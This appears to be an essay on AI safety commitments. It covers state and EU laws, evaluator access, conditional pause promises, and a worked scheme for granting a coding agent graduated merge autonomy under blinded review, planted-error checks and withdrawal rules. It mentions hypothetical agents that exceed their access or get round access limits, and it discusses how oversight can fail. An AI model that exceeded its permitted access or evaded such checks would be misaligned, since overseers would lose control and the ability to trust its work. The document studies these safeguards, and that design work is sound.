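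Critics had expected more because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objects that assessors can't read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four teams seem able to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for such assessments and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Assessors can ask to speak to more people.

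The criticism seems fair, and Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Documents show what a company chose to record, so they may leave out things an engineer would know, such as which test everyone has stopped trusting. But these are pilots, and Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow theirs with a broader assessment in early 2027.

### What three laws require

Williams and Freund note that companies' voluntary scaling policies became a model for rules in California, New York and the European Union. All three call for the largest developers to write down thresholds, but none specifies how high those thresholds should be.

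Most of the duties in California's SB 53 apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10^26 operations. Such a developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk. It may change the framework, but must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. It must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of its models, which could include the risks of letting them act alone.

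SB 53 makes a developer's promise enforceable only as long as the developer leaves it in place. A developer that expects to miss its own threshold can loosen it first and explain why afterwards.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, closely follows California's law. The version legislators passed in 2025 would also have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments removed this ban.

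The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it gives companies a recognised way to show they comply with the binding AI Act. For the most capable models, signatories must have a framework that defines measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one tier the model hasn't reached. They may proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable. They can rewrite the framework, but must record the reasons and send the new version to the European Commission's AI Office.

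| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | The company chooses and explains them | Much the same | The company chooses them, but they must be measurable |
| Rewriting | Allowed, with a published justification within 30 days | Much the same | Allowed, with the new version sent to the AI Office within five business days |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
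| Date | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Fines possible since 2 August 2026 |

A $1 million fine makes almost no difference to the developer facing a $500 million delay. If its turnover were $10 billion, the maximum EU fine would be $300 million, which would raise the expected loss from breaking the promise from $400 million to $460 million, still less than the $500 million from the delay. The state laws probably do more by making discovery more likely than through their fines, since they require companies to report serious incidents, and SB 53 protects employees who report dangers. In the EU, the Commission can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model, a power that neither state law gives its regulators.

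Companies may also keep the promises in their scaling policies separate from their legal duties. Anthropic addresses SB 53 in a separate compliance framework, and OpenAI has its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it expects to update as its processes and the law change. A promise that appears only in the voluntary policy could be hard to enforce. However, SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, with an exception for honest and reasonable mistakes, so a company that misdescribes its voluntary policy risks breaking the law.

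### Lawsuits and contracts

*California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the company knowingly developed models without the necessary safeguards. The lawsuit describes July's attack on Hugging Face as a foreseeable result of flawed tests and poor oversight. OpenAI says it has improved safety since the summer.

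The suit also accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims, as Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reports, so it bears on stated safety practices. If a court accepts that claim, it could become expensive for a developer to act differently from what it tells the public. The allegation that OpenAI endangered people doesn't depend on the company's promises, since a company can be careless without breaking any.

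Liability for deception encourages companies to make vague promises. It is easier to prove that a company broke a promise to run 3,000 tests than to prove that it broke a promise to take safety seriously, so a cautious legal department will prefer the second. A law that requires companies to publish thresholds limits this effect only if it also requires the thresholds to be specific, as the EU's rules partly do.

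State attorneys general also have leverage over OpenAI. According to the campaign Not For Private Gain, when OpenAI restructured, they secured commitments about safety decisions, including how quickly to resume training after a dangerous incident. OpenAI's nonprofit kept full control over these decisions, but the campaign sees early signs that the nonprofit isn't exercising enough oversight, so someone still needs to enforce such commitments.

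An ordinary company can make itself liable by contract. The company with the coding agent could promise customers that an engineer will approve every merge until the agent passes the stated test, and agree to pay them $1 million if it breaks the promise. Skipping reviews would save $100,000 a year. Even with a 20% chance of discovery, the expected penalty would be $200,000, so keeping the promise would be cheaper for at least the first year.

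### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic's two remaining promises to delay development depend on its competitors. If it has a clear lead in highly capable models, it promises to delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes its lead is significant. It also promises to delay if every competitor with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic can't yet match their precautions. Its commitment is weaker if one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. In that case, it will make a significant effort to do as well, but won't necessarily delay.

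The reasoning is that a careful company that pauses alone loses its influence and its ability to do safety research, while less careful ones continue. Whether this makes the world less safe depends on how much of the risk comes from the company that pauses. Suppose a careful company adds 0.5 percentage points to the yearly risk of catastrophe and three competitors add 1.5 points each, for a total of 5. If the careful company pauses, its 0.5 points disappear. The total still rises if losing its research and example makes each competitor more than about 11% riskier. If all four companies had contributed equally, the others would have to become more than about 33% riskier for the total to rise.

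The argument is therefore strongest for a company that really is much safer than its competitors, and most companies would like to believe they are. It also leaves out the possibility that a pause would influence others. Williams and Freund think a pause would have credibly signaled that Anthropic considered the risks serious, and could have helped bring about collective action.

A conditional promise can work if each company would rather pause with the others than race ahead of them. In this example, the numbers show how much a company values each outcome.

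| | Competitor pauses | Competitor continues |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 10 | 0 |
| Company continues | 8 | 4 |

If the company thinks its competitor will pause with probability p, pausing is worth 10p and continuing is worth 8p + 4(1 − p). Pausing is better when p is above two-thirds. A credible promise from the competitor, with some way to check it, could raise p above that level. But if continuing alone were worth 12 instead of 8, the company would do better to continue whatever its competitor did, and only a penalty could hold it to a promise to pause.

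The objection to Anthropic's commitments is that they would rarely apply. If Anthropic had five competitors with highly capable models, and each independently had a 90% chance of making a strong case for safety, there would be only a 59% chance that all five could. One careless company is enough to suspend Anthropic's duty to match the others. Neither promise to delay covers a close race in which at least one competitor has weak safeguards, which is when a pause might be most valuable. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a commitment applies.

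Anthropic's older policy was also conditional, because it let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. But Williams and Freund point out that the company used to start with strong safeguards and needed a reason to weaken them, whereas it now starts with weaker ones and needs evidence about its competitors to strengthen them. As a result, uncertainty about competitors now favours carrying on instead of caution. Williams and Freund still prefer the new policy on balance, because they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused and think an honest policy is better than a promise it wouldn't keep.

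Competitors can make matching promises at the same time. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House. President Trump said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the companies agreed to deadlines in December. Each will form a safety monitoring team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and have minimum internal standards for its safety controls by the end of January. Each also aims to have an independent board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance.

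Hiring an auditor puts a company at little competitive disadvantage when its main competitors must do the same. But the pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. Each company also writes its own minimum standards, so the accord doesn't yet give any of them confidence that the others would pause. Companies have good reason to expose a competitor's failures, but they can't see inside one another's laboratories, and they all benefit if the standards are easy to meet.

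Competition is a much weaker excuse for the company with the coding agent. If a rival lets its agent merge code without review, the company may lose some business by waiting, but copying the rival would not make its own customers any safer.

### A regulator that can refuse

When a medical device needs authorisation, the FDA can refuse it, and the maker can't legally sell the device. The maker bears the cost of the delay while the evidence is missing, so it has a strong reason to run a convincing trial. An AI developer that judges itself under its own scaling policy can decide that its evidence is good enough and release the model the same day.

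An independent judge can still change its standard, as the FDA's approval of aducanumab showed. But when the agency changed its reasoning, outsiders could compare the decision with its advisers' votes. A company's internal decision rarely leaves such a clear public record.

The FDA's power to withdraw a product is slower to use. In 2011 it approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, on the condition that the maker ran another trial to confirm the benefit. In 2019 the trial showed no benefit. The FDA proposed withdrawing approval in 2020, but the maker contested the proposal, and the FDA did not make a final decision until April 2023. The drug stayed on sale throughout, so the delay benefited the company.

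One way to avoid that problem is to have an AI agent's permission expire on a fixed date unless someone renews it. The people who want the agent to keep its autonomy then have to produce the evidence, and if the renewal is late, engineers go back to approving merges.

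## A worked commitment for a software agent, from first permission to withdrawal

Several organisations have published schemes for giving AI agents more autonomy in stages. An agent usually starts with little freedom, earns more through its record and can lose it quickly. The schemes are much less clear about how much evidence a promotion requires.

*The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, names its four levels after jobs, from intern to principal. Before an agent may act without approval, it must spend at least four weeks making recommendations, and people must accept more than 95% of them. The top level requires another eight weeks, accuracy above 99% and no critical incidents. But the framework sets no minimum number of actions. An agent that made 20 recommendations in four weeks, all accepted, would meet the accuracy requirement, although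 it might still fail one time in seven.

*Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, does specify how many actions to count, but the number is small. It describes a system that scores an agent from 0 to 100 over its latest 50 actions. An agent needs a score of 96 to enter the top tier and leaves it below 91, and the gap keeps it from switching repeatedly between tiers. At 10,000 merges a year, 50 actions take less than two days, and an agent that does harm in 1% of its actions has a 61% chance of completing 50 without harm.

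Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, promote an agent one skill at a time, and only if people rarely correct its work and do so less often than three evaluation periods earlier. Read literally, the second condition bars an agent that has never been corrected, because its correction rate can't fall. Weber and Taneja also warn that few corrections may mean reviewers have stopped paying attention, and suggest testing reviewers with planted errors.

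Meta's scheme, RADAR, has by far the largest record. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720. Many of these changes come from "runbooks", standing instructions to an AI agent for one type of job, such as removing unused code. A runbook qualifies if its changes caused no production incidents in the past 60 days and engineers seldom rejected or reverted them. Each runbook has a daily limit, and every change must also pass a risk score and an AI review.

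RADAR's changes had a third of the revert rate and a fiftieth of the incident rate of other changes. RADAR picks the changes least likely to cause trouble, so these figures don't show that dropping human review was harmless. Meta also relaxed one risk limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues report no loss of safety, but acknowledge that other things may have changed at the same time. They don't publish the revert rate or the number of merges that a runbook needs to qualify.

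| Scheme | Who or what promotes the agent | What lowers its autonomy | How it recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance | Named owners, plus a risk committee for the top level | Any significant incident at the top level | Not stated |
| AWS | The score, if it stays high for 50 actions | A low safety score or a detected attack on the agent | The score again |
| Weber and Taneja | The correction rate and a person's recorded approval | Too many corrections or unfamiliar inputs | The full criteria and a new approval |
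| Khan and K S | A scorecard from a reference set of tasks | Any measure that crosses its limit | Not stated |
| Meta's RADAR | A 60-day record | An incident, which can bring a permanent ban | Presumably 60 clean days, unless banned |

Some teams do without a threshold. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a small OpenAI team whose agents wrote about a million lines of code and often merge their own changes. Human review is optional because "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". Optional review is reasonable for a test product with a few hundred internal users, but much less so for software that handles customers' money.

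None of these schemes appears to limit the overall chance of a false pass when an agent can keep trying. The company with the coding agent can set such a limit in a document of about two pages.

### The commitment (an illustration)

1. **Permissions.** Under permission 1, an engineer approves every change before the agent merges it. Under permission 2, the agent merges changes itself, and engineers review a random half within three working days. The agent can't tell which half. Under permission 3, it merges alone in five named repositories, and engineers review a random tenth. Changes to logins, payments and customer databases always need approval.
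2. **Harmful change.** A change is harmful if, within 30 days of merging, it stops customers from using a service for more than ten minutes, loses or exposes their data, or creates a serious security flaw. A change that would have done so if a reviewer hadn't stopped it also counts. It doesn't matter whose fault it was.
3. **Classification.** Two engineers from another division classify every suspected harmful change. They see it without its author's name, mixed with changes written by people, and don't know the running count or what depends on it. If they disagree, the change counts as harmful.
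4. **Thresholds.** For permission 2, the agent needs 368 approved changes with no harmful change among those it submitted. For permission 3, it needs 3,690 reviewed changes with none harmful. Each permission allows a first attempt and one retry in any two years, whichever agent makes them.
5. **Checks on reviewers.** During each trial, people outside the team put 40 harmful changes into the review queue without merging them. The judge divides the required number of clean changes by the share that reviewers find. Below 80%, the trial is void.
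6. **Updates.** The company uses a fixed version of the model. Any update follows the table of updates attached to the commitment.
7. **Amendments.** An engineering manager who can't see the count decides on amendments and logs the date, the reason and the number of changes completed. Stricter terms apply at once, and looser ones only from the next trial.
8. **Judge.** An outside testing firm, paid a fixed fee, keeps the count and decides whether the agent has passed. The company may grant less autonomy than the result allows, but never more.
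9. **Publication.** The company publishes these terms before the first counted change. It publishes every result, amendment and suspension within 14 days, and the judge may publish its own account.
10. **Withdrawal.** If the agent loses or exposes customer data, or gets round a limit on its access, it returns to permission 1 at once. Any engineer on call can order this. Two harmful changes within 2,500 merges lower the agent by one permission. Permission 3 expires after a year unless there were at most four harmful changes in the latest 10,000 merges.
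11. **Restoration.** An agent lowered by the two-change rule must meet the threshold again with new changes, using one of its remaining attempts. After a suspension, the company must also explain the cause and show that the repaired agent passes a test the old one fails. If the judge finds that the agent didn't take the action at all, its permission returns immediately.

### Why these numbers

Permission 2 requires a harmful rate below 1 in 100, and permission 3 requires one below 1 in 1,000. With a single attempt and a 5% chance of a false pass, the clean-trial formula would require 299 clean changes for permission 2 and 2,995 for permission 3. Splitting the 5% equally between a first attempt and a retry raises these numbers to 368 and about 3,690. A good agent, which does harm once in 10,000 changes, has a 69% chance of reaching permission 3 on the first attempt and a 90% chance of reaching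 it within two.

A limit of 1 harmful change in 1,000 makes sense if a harmful change costs about $10,000 on average, because a $10 review then just pays for itself. If the average cost is $50,000, the limit should be 1 in 5,000, and the first attempt would take about 18,440 clean changes.

The limit of 1 in 100 would be lax if an agent with that record could keep permission 2, but under the withdrawal rule it would usually lose that permission after about 400 merges, or two weeks' work. By then it would have merged about four harmful changes, at a cost of $40,000. A company that can't accept that loss should make the first trial longer.

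Only reviewed changes count as clean. In the sessions that Khan and K S studied, about 23% of the episodes in which an agent edited code ended without any independent check after the last edit, so an absence of complaints isn't much evidence that a change is clean. The length of the permission 3 trial therefore depends on the share of merges that engineers review. At 10,000 merges a year, the trial takes about four and a half months if they review everything, nine months if they review half, and 22 months if they review a fifth.

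The two-change rule also helps with mediocre agents. An agent that does harm once in 2,000 changes has a 29% chance of reaching permission 3 within two attempts. If it does, the rule has an 89% chance of demoting it within a year, or 54% if the company notices only half the harmful changes. But the rule also gives a good agent about a 15% chance of losing a permission each year through bad luck.

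Medical trials suggest why the classifiers shouldn't know what depends on their answer. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports that assessors exaggerated a treatment's benefit on subjective yes-or-no outcomes when they knew who had received it, making the odds ratios about 36% more favourable. A later review, *The impact of blinding on trial results*, rates the certainty of the evidence as low overall but moderate where researchers compared blinded and unblinded assessors within the same trial. If a similar bias made 1 harmful change in 1,000 look like 1 in 1,560, a bad agent's chance of passing the permission 3 trial would rise from 2.5% to about 9%. Removing the author's name from a change won't always hide that the agent wrote it, since engineers may recognise its style.

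The log has to show who made each decision as well as which account merged the change. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) examined 54 changes merged by bot accounts. A person had reviewed 33 of them before the merge. The other 21 had no recorded review, and the logs couldn't show whether someone had set up the merge in advance or the agent had acted on its own.

### Which updates keep the permission

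*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) distinguishes valid evidence from evidence that still applies. A sound trial can give the company little information about an agent that now has a different model, tools or memory. The agent's surroundings also matter. In Shajari's example, a trading agent loses some of its authority in a market crash even though the agent itself hasn't changed.

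| Update | What happens |
|---|---|
| New servers, better logging, or the removal of a tool or access right | The agent keeps its permission |
| Reworded instructions, a new version of an existing tool, or a named repository that moves to a new database | Short retest |
| A new model, a new tool or access right, or memory that carries over between tasks | The agent returns to permission 1 and starts again |

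In the short retest, engineers approve every change until the agent has completed 368 changes without a harmful one, which takes about two weeks. The agent also repeats 300 old tasks, some of which give it an incentive to exceed its access. As in the AWS scheme, the agent fails if it takes a single unauthorised action. After three short retests, the agent needs a full trial, because several small changes can add up to a large one.

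The short retest would catch a disastrous update but could easily miss a moderately bad one. If an update raised the harmful rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the agent would still have a 69% chance of completing the 368 changes without a harmful one. The company would have to depend on the two-change rule to detect the problem. An update made during a trial for more autonomy also restarts that trial's count, unless the update is in the first row of the table.

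### An agent that passes

Suppose the first trial starts in January 2027. Reviewers find 36 of the 40 planted changes, or 90%, so the agent needs 409 clean changes instead of 368. It completes them in just over two weeks. The judge waits another 30 days for late problems and grants permission 2 in February.

In April the model's developer releases a better version. The company wants to use it, but switching would return the agent to permission 1, so the company pays to keep the old version until the trial ends.

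In August, an unreviewed change takes the search page down for 15 minutes. The classifiers label it harmful. The trial continues because its result depends on a random sample of changes, and this one wasn't in it. Adding only the bad changes from outside the sample would make the agent look worse than it is. But the change counts towards withdrawal, and a second one within 2,500 merges would return the agent to permission 1.

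No second one occurs. Reviewers again find 90% of the planted changes, so the agent needs 4,100 clean reviews, which it reaches in December after about 8,200 merges. In January 2028 the judge announces that it has passed. Engineers who initially saw a 30% chance that the agent was bad, meaning it had a harmful rate of 1 in 1,000, should now put that chance at about 1.5%. The company grants permission 3, and the yearly cost of reviews falls from $50,000 to $10,000.

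### A harmful change near the end

Now suppose the agent has 3,949 clean reviews when its next reviewed change stops customers from paying for 40 minutes. The managers have already told investors that reviews will end in January. They argue that an engineer's request was ambiguous, that the test server was down that day, and that one fault in almost 4,000 changes is an excellent record.

All of this may be true. A good agent is nearly three times as likely as a bad one to make exactly one harmful change in the trial, so this agent is probably good. But if the company accepted an excuse whenever an agent made only one harmful change, a bad agent's chance of passing an attempt would rise from 2.5% to nearly 12%. The company chose this trial when it could have chosen a longer one that allowed one failure.

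Amazon has had a similar dispute. After the *Financial Times* linked a brief outage in December 2025 to AI, Amazon blamed "user error", specifically badly configured access controls. It said the same mistake could happen with any developer tool, but it also introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems. After further outages, the newspaper reported that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes by junior colleagues. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon denied this requirement and said only one of the incidents involved AI. Outsiders can't easily settle such an argument, so the commitment defines harm by what a change does, regardless of whose fault it was.

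The classifiers, who know nothing about the investors, call the payment failure harmful, and the attempt ends. The managers propose excluding changes made while the test server is down. The manager in charge of amendments accepts this for the next trial and also forbids the agent to merge while the server is down. The merge ban applies immediately because it makes the rules stricter.

The agent stays at permission 2 and starts its retry, which takes about ten more months and costs roughly $33,000 in reviews that permission 3 would have avoided. The company publishes the failure within 14 days, and the investors learn that their savings will be late.

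### What the commitment fails to cover

The trial gives almost no protection against rare disasters. An agent that would destroy something irreplaceable once in 100,000 merges has a 96% chance of getting through the trial's 3,690 changes without doing so, and would then cause such a loss about once a decade. Suspending the agent afterwards, as California did with Cruise's cars, can only prevent a repeat, so the company has to keep the agent away from anything whose loss it couldn't accept.

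New kinds of task are another gap. If only 12 of the 3,690 reviewed changes involved sending emails to customers, and all 12 were clean, the harmful rate for such changes could still be as high as 22%. The company could require approval for any kind of change with fewer than 59 clean examples, since 59 would be enough to rule out a harmful rate above 5%. Someone would still have to notice that a task was new, and that shouldn't be left to the agent.

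The document also assumes a single agent. Suppose the company runs 20 copies, and an update to a shared library leads each of them to make the same harmful change on the same day. Each copy then has only one harmful change on its record, so the two-change rule demotes none of them. Counting all the copies together would catch this, but 20 good agents would make 200,000 merges a year and would almost certainly trigger the rule by chance. The company would need a new limit for the whole group, and a suspension would have to stop every copy that uses the same model. AWS limits a chain of agents that pass work to one another to the autonomy of its least trusted member, but this doesn't help when all the agents are equally trusted and make the same mistake.

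A suspension can also come too late for work already in progress. Shajari describes a trading agent's order that is queued while the agent has permission and goes through after its limit has been cut. The coding agent could likewise have a dozen approved changes waiting, so the server has to check the permission again at each merge.

Finally, some harm builds up over many changes. Lopopolo found that agents copied the poor patterns already in the code, and the team at one point spent every Friday cleaning up. An agent could pass the trial with thousands of individually harmless changes and still leave the company with software that its engineers no longer understand.
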